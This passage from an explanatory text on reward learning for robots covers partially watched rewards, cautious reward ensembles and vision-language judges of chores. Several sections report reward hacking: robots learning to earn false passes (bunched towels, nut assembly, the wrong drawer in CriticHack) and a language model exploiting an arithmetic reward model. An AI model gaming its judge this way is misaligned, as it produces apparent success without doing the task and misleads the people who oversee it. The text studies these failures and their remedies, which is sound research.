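steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, including the monitor's, and $H$ is the length of the longest episode. The symbol ρ stands for the smallest chance, above zero, that the monitor shows a reward. An owner who answers one request in twenty makes the limit 20 times as large as one who always answers.

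No method can avoid the factor of 1/ρ. Kazemipour and colleagues show this in a simpler problem, where the learner repeatedly chooses among a few options. It must see a certain number of rewards to tell the options apart, so if it sees only a fraction ρ of its rewards, it has to make 1/ρ times as many choices.

The formula is more useful for showing what makes learning harder than for predicting how long it will take. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor $1/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5)$ alone is 10¹³, whereas the robots in the experiments learned in thousands of steps. The researchers tuned the algorithm's settings by hand instead of using the ones in the proof.

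### Extending the reward across a room

Monitored MBIE-EB has to count visits to each state, but the plant-watering room has far too many states to count this way, so Mohammedalamen and Bowling used neural networks instead.

The simulated room is ten squares by ten, with eight plants in random places. The robot can move one square, water or stay still, and it sees an 11-by-11 window centred on itself. Every plant starts fully dry, and the reward for watering is again +1 for a plant that isn't yet wet, −1 for a wet one and −0.2 for bare floor. Each step has a 5 per cent chance of drying a randomly chosen plant by one level. An episode lasts 100 steps and offers 16 useful waterings at the start, plus up to about five more as the plants dry out.

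One network is the reward model, and its input describes the room but not whether anybody is watching. A second network estimates the value of each action.

In the first experiment, the robot could ask to see its reward on any step, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. A robot with a reward model soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. One that treated unseen rewards as 0 asked constantly, and one that skipped the update when it couldn't see the reward asked whenever it watered. The last two methods had already shown these faults on a nine-cell grid, and using neural networks didn't fix them.

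The robot with the reward model got worse after about 6 million training steps, when its return fell and it began asking again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect a loss of *plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn. At one step a second, 6 million steps would take about ten weeks, so a robot meant to keep learning for years would need a remedy.

In the second experiment, the robot could no longer ask. Each half of the room had four plants, and the robot always saw its rewards in the left half and never in the right. This problem is unsolvable under Parisi and colleagues' definition, because the robot would see the same things whether watering on the right was good or bad.

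The robot nevertheless watered the plants on both sides and earned about the same reward from each. A robot that counted silence as 0 neglected the right half and often spilled water on the floor. One that skipped the update watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near the walls.

To measure how well the reward model carried over, Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared its average squared error where rewards are hidden with its error where they are visible:

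$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R - r^E)^2 \mid \text{reward hidden}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R - r^E)^2 \mid \text{reward seen}\right]}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the reward model's prediction and $r^E$ is the true environment reward. A ratio near 1 means the model is about as accurate in unwatched places as in watched ones. A ratio far above 1 is a sign of *overgeneralisation*, in which the model wrongly extends what it learned. In the half-watched room, the ratio was $1.004 \pm 0.013$.

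This success depended on the robot's visual input being a window centred on itself, in which a plant on the right looks just like one on the left, apart from the position of the walls. It also depended on the true rewards being the same on both sides, which the researchers had arranged.

### Cacti in the unwatched half

The third experiment added four cacti to the right half, where the robot never sees a reward. Watering a cactus earns −1. The robot's input distinguishes plants from cacti with a three-number code, [1, 1, 0] for a plant and [0, 1, 1] for a cactus. The robot still watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

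The reward model was trained only on ratings for watering plants and watering bare floor. It could have learned "water anything that isn't floor" or "water only things with the plants' exact code". Both rules fit the watched half perfectly, and the network learned something close to the first.

The ratio in this experiment was about 2.05 billion because the reward model made almost no errors in the watched half. For example, an average squared error of 0.2 in the unwatched half and 0.0000000001 in the watched half would give a ratio of 2 billion. The ratio doesn't measure how much difference the household would notice. If further training cut the watched error tenfold, the ratio would rise to 20 billion, although the robot would treat the cacti exactly as before.

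The ratio also varied so much between runs that its reported margin of error, 6.83 × 10¹³, is more than 30,000 times as large as the ratio itself. The number of times the robot waters a cactus is a better measure of the damage.

A low ratio can also mislead, since a reward model that is equally wrong everywhere would score 1. And a home robot couldn't calculate the ratio, because the numerator requires the true rewards in places where nobody gives them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling could calculate it only because they had written the rewards themselves.

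### Caution from disagreement

If many reward models fit the watched examples equally well, the robot can train several and see where they disagree. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues developed a method that does this in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021). They tested it on a program that chose among eleven actions for each handwritten digit. Ten actions each named a digit and earned 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which they describe as asking for help, always earned 0.25.

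When shown pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct, a program with a single reward model asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time, because one overconfident prediction among ten was enough to beat 0.25. A program that planned for the worst of 20 reward models asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothing pictures and 68 per cent of pictures of letters. The letters it still treated as digits were ones that look like them, such as O, S and I. With real digits, it asked for help only 2 per cent of the time.

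Nobody had told the program that the eleventh action was safe. All the networks predicted a reward of 0.25 for it, but their predictions for the other actions differed.

These results come from planning for one picture at a time. When the program made a single plan for all the clothing pictures, it requested help with only 29 per cent of them. With a single plan, the method picks the reward models that predict the lowest reward on average over the whole collection, and a model that predicts low reward for shoes may predict high reward for shirts.

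Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted the method to the plant-watering robot as follows:

1. They trained 500 reward models on the rewards from the watched half, starting each from different random weights.
2. They drew $N$ of these models, in this case ten, and had each one predict the reward for an action.
3. They averaged the $k$ lowest predictions.
4. They repeated this for 50 draws and averaged the results.
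5. They trained the robot's policy on this average in place of a single model's prediction.

Suppose ten models predict these rewards for watering an unfamiliar plant: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.9. The average of all ten (10-of-10) is 0.14, so a robot using it would water the plant. The average of the lowest five (5-of-10) is −0.40 and the lowest prediction (1-of-10) is −0.9, so a robot using either would leave the plant alone. For a familiar dry plant, all ten predictions would be close to 1, so the choice of $k$ would hardly matter.

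The fourth experiment tested this in a "botanical garden". The watched half had four ordinary plants and four cacti, so the robot could learn about both. The unwatched half had four of each as well, plus four plants with codes the robot had never seen. The table shows the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs:

| Plant | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
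| Ordinary, watched half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unwatched half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar, [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar, [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar, [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar, [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1] | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one reward model, the robot watered [1, 0, 0] more often than the ordinary plants in the watched half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling think this happened because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's [0, 1, 1], which makes it look like a "super-plant". The most cautious policy watered it less than a fifth as often and watered ordinary plants more often than before.

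Most of that reduction came from using many models rather than from assuming the worst. Averaging all ten predictions cut the waterings of [1, 0, 0] from 4.01 to 1.23, though the 4.01 is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Assuming the worst cut them further, to 0.75. This second drop is smaller but clearer, because the intervals for 1.23 and 0.75 don't overlap.

The experiment measures whether the robot holds back, but not whether it should. If [1, 0, 0] is a thirsty fern, the cautious robot neglects it. The method also depends on the reward models disagreeing. Random starting weights produce disagreement unrelated to gardening, and 500 networks of the same design, trained on the same examples, can all make the same mistake. This seems most likely in the cactus world, where the watched half held only one kind of plant, but the published tests don't include that world.

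### Both answers in the half-watched room

In the half-watched room, the lowest reward is −1, and the robot never sees a reward for anything it does on the right. A robot that assumes the worst would therefore treat every step there as earning −1, including rolling forward and standing still. If it started on the right, it would leave by the shortest route and not come back. This prediction follows from the definition and not from an experiment, because the room has too many states for Monitored MBIE-EB.

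A designer could tell the robot that moving and waiting always earn 0. The robot would then no longer avoid crossing the right half, but it would still have no reason to water anything there.

The robot that extends its learned reward waters everything on the right that looks dry. The table compares it with the pessimistic robot, counting only the two waterings that each fully dry plant needs at the start and assuming that the first robot treats cacti the same way. The pessimistic robot here is the version that correctly assumes moving is harmless.

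| What is in the unwatched half | Extends the learned reward | Assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Four plants | +8 | 0 |
| Four plants and four cacti | 8 − 8 = 0 | 0 |
| Four cacti | −8 | 0 |

The robot that extends its reward follows the same rule in every row. It earns 8 in the first row because the rewards on the right happen to match those on the left. The plants look the same on both sides, which is a good reason to expect the rewards to match. But the plants on the right might be artificial, or the owner might water them by hand and not want help.

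Choosing between the two robots requires an estimate of how likely the rewards are to match. If carrying the rule over gains $g$ when they match and loses $l$ when they don't, extending it is better on average when the chance of a match is above

$$\frac{l}{g+l}$$

When the stakes are equal, as with plants and cacti, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the possible loss is 99 times the gain, as it might be when the robot dusts an unfamiliar vase, the threshold is 99 per cent. The pessimistic robot ignores the chance that the learned reward is right, and the robot with one reward model acts as if that chance were 100 per cent. The cautious method is between these two, but it estimates the chance from how much its networks disagree.

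Pessimism also requires somebody to say what the worst possible reward is. In the plant world it is −1, but a home has no obvious limit, since a robot that floods a bathroom may also ruin the ceiling below. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies a learner whose losses can be arbitrarily large and which can always abstain for a reward of 0. Its guarantee relies on a different assumption, that rewards are *Lipschitz*, which means that they can change only so fast as the situation changes:

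$$|r(x) - r(y)| \le L\,d(x,y)$$

Here $d(x,y)$ measures how different two situations are, and $L$ is the fastest rate of change allowed. If $L$ were known, a robot could calculate how bad an unfamiliar situation might be from the nearest rated one.

The cactus world shows why the robot can't learn $L$ from watched places alone. Suppose $d$ counts how many of the three numbers in the code differ. Watering a dry plant, [1, 1, 0], earns 1 and watering the floor, [0, 0, 0], earns −0.2. The reward changes by 1.2 over a distance of 2, so $L = 0.6$ fits both observed rewards. A cactus is also at a distance of 2 from a dry plant, so the robot would conclude that watering a cactus earns at least 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The true reward is −1, which requires an $L$ of at least 1.

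### What no data could settle

More training in the watched half wouldn't have helped. The robot already predicted the rewards there almost perfectly, and it would have seen the same ratings if the cacti had needed water. Wang (2026) proves a general version of this in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*. Wang considers two worlds that look the same to the learner whatever it does, but in which success and failure are reversed. The learner can check whether it succeeded, for a penalty, but suppose it never checks.

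If outcomes range from 0 to 1, any policy's average scores in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so each policy scores 0.5 or less in at least one of them. If the best policy for each world scores 1 there, then in at least one world the learner has at least a 50% chance of ending up with a policy that falls short by 0.5 or more, however much other data it collects.

It doesn't apply if the learner has a reliable reason to rule out one of the worlds. For example, a designer might know, or an owner might say, that all potted plants in this home need water, which the learner can't infer from the ratings on the left.

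A few judgements can be enough if they can come from any situation the learner might face. Wang also trained a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it could exploit, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 32 per cent. When the training also checked the true outcome of 5 per cent of the answers, accuracy reached 98 per cent, as high as when every answer was checked. In the half-watched room, the robot receives a rating for everything it does on the left, far more than 5 per cent of its actions, but none of those ratings is for watering a cactus. If the owner moved one cactus to the left half for an afternoon, the robot would learn more than it would from another million steps among the ferns.

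The plant and treasure experiments were all simulations, and their monitor always showed either the true reward or nothing. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave real robots and untruthful rewards to future work. A reward model learned from real people's feedback would also extend their mistakes to unwatched places. If the owner praises the robot for watering a fern that is already wet, the robot may flood the ferns in the other half of the room, where nobody will correct it.

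## Vision-language models as judges of chores

The plant-watering robot learned its reward from ratings given in the room where it worked. A robot with arms and cameras now often gets its reward from a vision-language model that scores a video of each attempt. The judgements behind that score come mostly from people in laboratories who have never seen the robot's home. The fourth premise, that judgements already seen are a good guide to the rest, then requires judgements of other people's robots to predict how one family would judge the way a robot handles its towels.

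### From video to reward

The judge takes a description of the task, such as "put the mug in the sink", and some frames from the robot's camera. It usually outputs a success score, an estimate of progress, or a comparison between two attempts or moments. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods and warns that similar-looking outputs can have different meanings. A 0.6 might mean that the towel is 60 per cent folded, or that there is a 60 per cent chance the folding is finished.

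Engineers can use the score as the reward $r_t$, either once at the end of an attempt or every few steps. They can also use it to sort recorded attempts and have the robot imitate the best ones. A robot that learns directly from the score keeps trying new behaviour and repeats whatever scores well, including anything the judge overrates, whereas one that imitates selected recordings can only pick up mistakes already in them.

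### Making failures out of successes

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, from which a judge learns little about failure. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by converting recordings of success into examples of failure.

They first compared types of score in simulation. Robots learned faster from a judge trained to estimate progress than from one trained only to detect success, so they chose a five-level scale. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. Robots trained with more accurate judges also performed better, with a correlation of 0.83.

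The main source of video was Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Lee and colleagues took at most 1,200 recordings from each dataset in it, scored them all 5, and made failures in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video earns only partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove".
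- They kept the instruction and cut the video off early, so that the task was unfinished.

Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. The researchers added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score real robots' successes and failures. This gave 45,072 training examples and 2,831 test examples, and a person checked each test example. Without the manufactured failures, the average error of the smaller judge rose from 0.845 levels to 1.450.

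The team trained judges with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B) and compared them with 20 other models. The table shows a selection:

| Model | Rank out of 22 | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7 | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 |
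| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with further training on the new data, which improved it by 0.227 levels. The gain was only 0.079 levels on the RoboArena attempts, where the failures were real and people gave the scores. GPT-5 mini's second place may also overstate its ability, since the model helped write and check the labels.

Accuracy varied a lot between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on a set closer to housework, in which two arms reach for a towel or unfold it.

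Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks it hadn't seen before, with a score at the end of each attempt. They compared RoboReward 8B with a person and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model made for robotics. The table shows success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
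| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A learned judge can clearly improve a real robot, though 20 trials are too few to measure the gap to human rewards precisely. The judge also saved little human time. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so it included at least 86 attempts. At ten seconds per verdict, a person could judge 86 attempts in about 14 minutes. An automatic judge is more useful when a robot has to make thousands of attempts or when nobody is home.

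### Progress by the clock

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) needed no human scores. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording of a completed task and labelled each with the share of the recording's time that had passed, so a frame 30 per cent of the way through counted as 0.3 progress. The recordings came from 24 datasets of robots, human hands and simulations.

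They used these labels to train three separate judges, all starting from Qwen3-VL 8B. One estimates progress in tenths, one decides whether the task is complete, and one compares two moments. Elapsed time is only a rough measure of progress, though. If a robot spends the first half of the video reaching for a towel, the halfway point is labelled 0.5 even though the towel is still untouched. After training, the progress judge came within 0.2 of the label 50.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.0 per cent. The completion judge's accuracy barely improved, from 69.2 to 69.4 per cent.

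In simulation, Wu and colleagues used each judge's score as a reward, updating the score every ten steps. The progress judge raised success from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent, compared with 60.7 per cent for the simulator's true reward. RoboReward 8B lowered success to 53.4 per cent, perhaps because it was trained to score finished attempts. These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single trained policy.

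For real robots, the researchers used the progress judge to sort recordings. They collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks and scored up to ten frames from each attempt. The robot then trained by imitation, with extra copies of the best attempts, shortened versions of promising ones, and none of the worst. The table shows success rates over 60 trials:

| Task | Before | Sorted by ordinary Qwen3-VL | Sorted by the trained progress judge |
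|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The trained judge helped on every task. Ordinary Qwen3-VL did slightly better with the tissue but made the robot much worse at opening a drawer, so even sorting can hurt performance if the judge is poor.

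### Stronger judges in late 2026

Newer models are much better at ranking finished attempts. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. When attempts at a task differed in how much the robot had completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time. Picking at random would have been right less than half the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is none, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.695, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.646 and RoboReward 4B scored 0.314.

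The same judges are much worse at following an attempt as it happens. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments, it detected 35.5 per cent of the setbacks, and about a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When it scored whole videos, 73.6 per cent of the setbacks it reported were real, but it detected only 24.4 per cent of all setbacks. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Five of the nine judges shown for that video lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before.

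A common test hides this weakness because it measures whether a judge's scores rise over the course of a successful video. Liang and colleagues point out that scores based only on elapsed time, ignoring the images, get a perfect mark on this test. Current judges therefore seem good enough to choose between finished attempts, but not to supply a reward at every step.

### Spreading one verdict over an attempt

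Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses human verdicts on whole attempts to get a signal for each step. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model of that name and its training method, Recap. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. As in *ROVE*, the reward is −1 for each step, with a large penalty for a failed attempt.

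From these labelled attempts, the team trains a value function $V$. For an attempt that is going well, $V$ is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. To judge what the robot did over $N$ steps, the method compares the value before and after:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage, as in COACH. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has about 100 steps left. If it has 80 left after ten more steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10. If it grabs the wrong edge and has 130 left after those ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 130 + 100 = −40.

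A value function also helps with mistakes whose effects show up late. Physical Intelligence's own summary of *π\*0.6* (2025) gives the example of an espresso machine's filter holder, which a robot may grip at a bad angle and then fail to insert. A good value function gives a lower estimate as soon as the bad grip occurs, so the robot learns to change the grip and not just the insertion.

The policy trains on all the steps, each labelled as having positive or negative advantage. When the robot is working, the engineers set the label to positive to get the better behaviour. Human corrections always count as positive, which is a generous assumption because people's takeovers in the *Q-OIL* study were clumsy. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts' corrections vary in quality.

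The household results are among the best reported. The team used button-up shirts to measure performance on varied laundry, and practice more than doubled the number of successful folds per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robot succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with T-shirts and shorts, but less often with button-up shirts. It also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, working for over two hours without interruption.

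One test used a standard close to a household preference, counting a T-shirt as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up. The shirt started in a position from which the robot often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time, so it evidently can learn a fussy standard from verdicts alone. But the test used a single orange T-shirt in a fixed starting position, and a household that folds five shirts a day would take eight months to supply 1,200 verdicts.

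This is also an easy case for the fourth premise, because the value function estimates the value of steps within attempts that people have judged, on the same task. People must still be paid to label attempts, reset the scene and intervene, as in other supervised training.

### False passes and false failures

A vision-language model can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one, and Lee and colleagues found both errors when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored their robot. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. The model's description of the closed-drawer video included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, though neither was clear from the footage.

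For a robot trained to get high scores, false passes are usually worse than false fails. Suppose a robot can either try to fold a towel, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, or bunch it up, which never produces a folded towel. At first, it tries to fold the towel in 95 of every 100 attempts and bunches it up in the other five. One judge is too strict and fails half of the good folds. Another is too lenient and passes 70 per cent of the bunched towels. Neither makes any other mistakes, and each pass earns a reward of 1.

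| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 71.5% | 96.5% |
| Average score for folding | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average score for bunching | 0 | 0.70 |
| What the robot learns to do | Fold | Bunch |
| Towels properly folded after training | 60% | 0% |

The lenient judge is far more accurate on the robot's original behaviour, but training on its scores makes the robot much worse at the chore. The robot learns to produce the few cases the judge gets wrong, so the judge's accuracy falls to 30 per cent. The strict judge still scores folding higher than bunching, though the smaller difference between the scores may slow learning.

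Errors spread evenly over everything the robot does are less harmful. If a judge passes any failed attempt with probability $f$ and fails any good one with probability $m$, a method that succeeds with probability $p$ has an average score of

$$f + p\,(1 - f - m)$$

This still rises with $p$ as long as $f + m$ is below 1. The lenient judge does so much damage because its mistakes all favour one behaviour that the robot can repeat. A strict judge can be just as harmful if it always marks the only method that works as a failure.

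Experiments support the general point. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), simulated learners whose reward included false passes did worse than a learner that got no reward for following instructions. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task. The robot's scores rose during training because it learned to trigger false passes, but it never completed the task.

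### Better at the task and worse at the same time

That failure would be obvious to anyone who looked at the robot's work. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that is easier to miss. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At the start, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts, and in 14.1 per cent it failed and opened the upper drawer further instead. The table shows how these rates changed with training, in percentage points:

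| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True state of the drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training with either learned judge, the robot opened the right drawer more often, but also the wrong one. The effect carried over to a real arm. Over 120 trials, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent to 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer, and to 10.0 per cent after training with the true reward. Success rose with both rewards.

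Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard formula for training that seeks high scores but penalises the policy for moving far from where it started. Each outcome $c$ becomes more or less common according to its score $r_c$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \propto p_{\text{old}}(c)\; e^{\,r_c/\beta}$$

A smaller β lets the policy change more. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures, where the robot mostly made little progress. If every attempt received its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while the other failures would become less common. After training, the measured rates were about 27 per cent for successes and 25 per cent for wrong-drawer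 failures.

A failure that scores above average becomes more common, even when success scores higher. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because most failures are easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance.

### What the judge isn't shown

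Over a third of the single camera views in Liang and colleagues' benchmark showed too little to judge the task fully. None of the 27 judges had a way to report this. Even when a view showed nothing relevant, most models that compared pairs of moments still reported progress.

In a monitored MDP, the observed reward for such a step should be ⊥. The judge gives a number instead, so the robot has no sign that it should ask somebody. This violates the truthfulness condition in Parisi and colleagues' proof. More cameras can help, though they can't show whether a towel is still damp. Five judges designed to take several views at once gave better results with a poor view and two others than with one good view.

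*Large Reward Models* bases its labels on elapsed time, so the last frame of a recording counts as complete by the standard of whoever made it, which may differ from a household's preferences. The judge can learn what one family wants only from the task description, so an owner might try adding details such as "in thirds, with the label inside".

The evidence on whether this would work is discouraging. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the specialised judges detected at most half of the setbacks in which a robot put something in the wrong place. General-purpose models detected them barely more often than their overall rate of reporting setbacks would predict. A mug placed neatly on the wrong shelf looks like success, and the right shelf differs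 between families.

A vision-language model may judge chores poorly in an unfamiliar kitchen, even when the preferences are ordinary. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that judges trained on large robot datasets can misjudge scenes that look different but mean the same thing. Liang and colleagues also cite a real-robot study by Tian and colleagues, in which learned reward models overrated unsafe behaviour that people rejected.

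### Remedies and remaining checks

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* uses a few demonstrations to improve the judge's prompt without changing the model. Luo and colleagues changed the images instead. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, redrew the scene and scored the new images with Robometer. The wrong drawer then appeared not to have moved, so the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts.

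Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. In a second task, stacking a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and the robot stopped stacking the decoy. A manufacturer could train a robot this way before delivery. But a robot in a home has no simulator that records where everything was, and undoing every side effect in the picture would be wrong if the owner cares about some of them.

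Luo and colleagues also propose a check before training. People label the starting policy's attempts, and the engineers compare the judge's average score for wrong-object attempts with its average for the attempts that wrong-object ones could replace. If the wrong-object average is higher, training will probably make those mistakes more common. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. The check needs 120 to 512 labels, which take 20 to 85 minutes at ten seconds each. Labeling all 5,040 attempts in one training run would take 14 hours. But the check can only catch kinds of mistake that the starting policy already makes and that somebody has thought to label.

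Someone therefore has to keep checking after training starts, and the towel example suggests checking the attempts that the lenient judge passed. At first, only about 6 per cent of those are bunched towels, so an owner who inspects ten has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one. Once the robot bunches half of its towels, bunched towels make up 54 per cent of the passes, and an owner who inspects three has about a 90 per cent chance of finding one.
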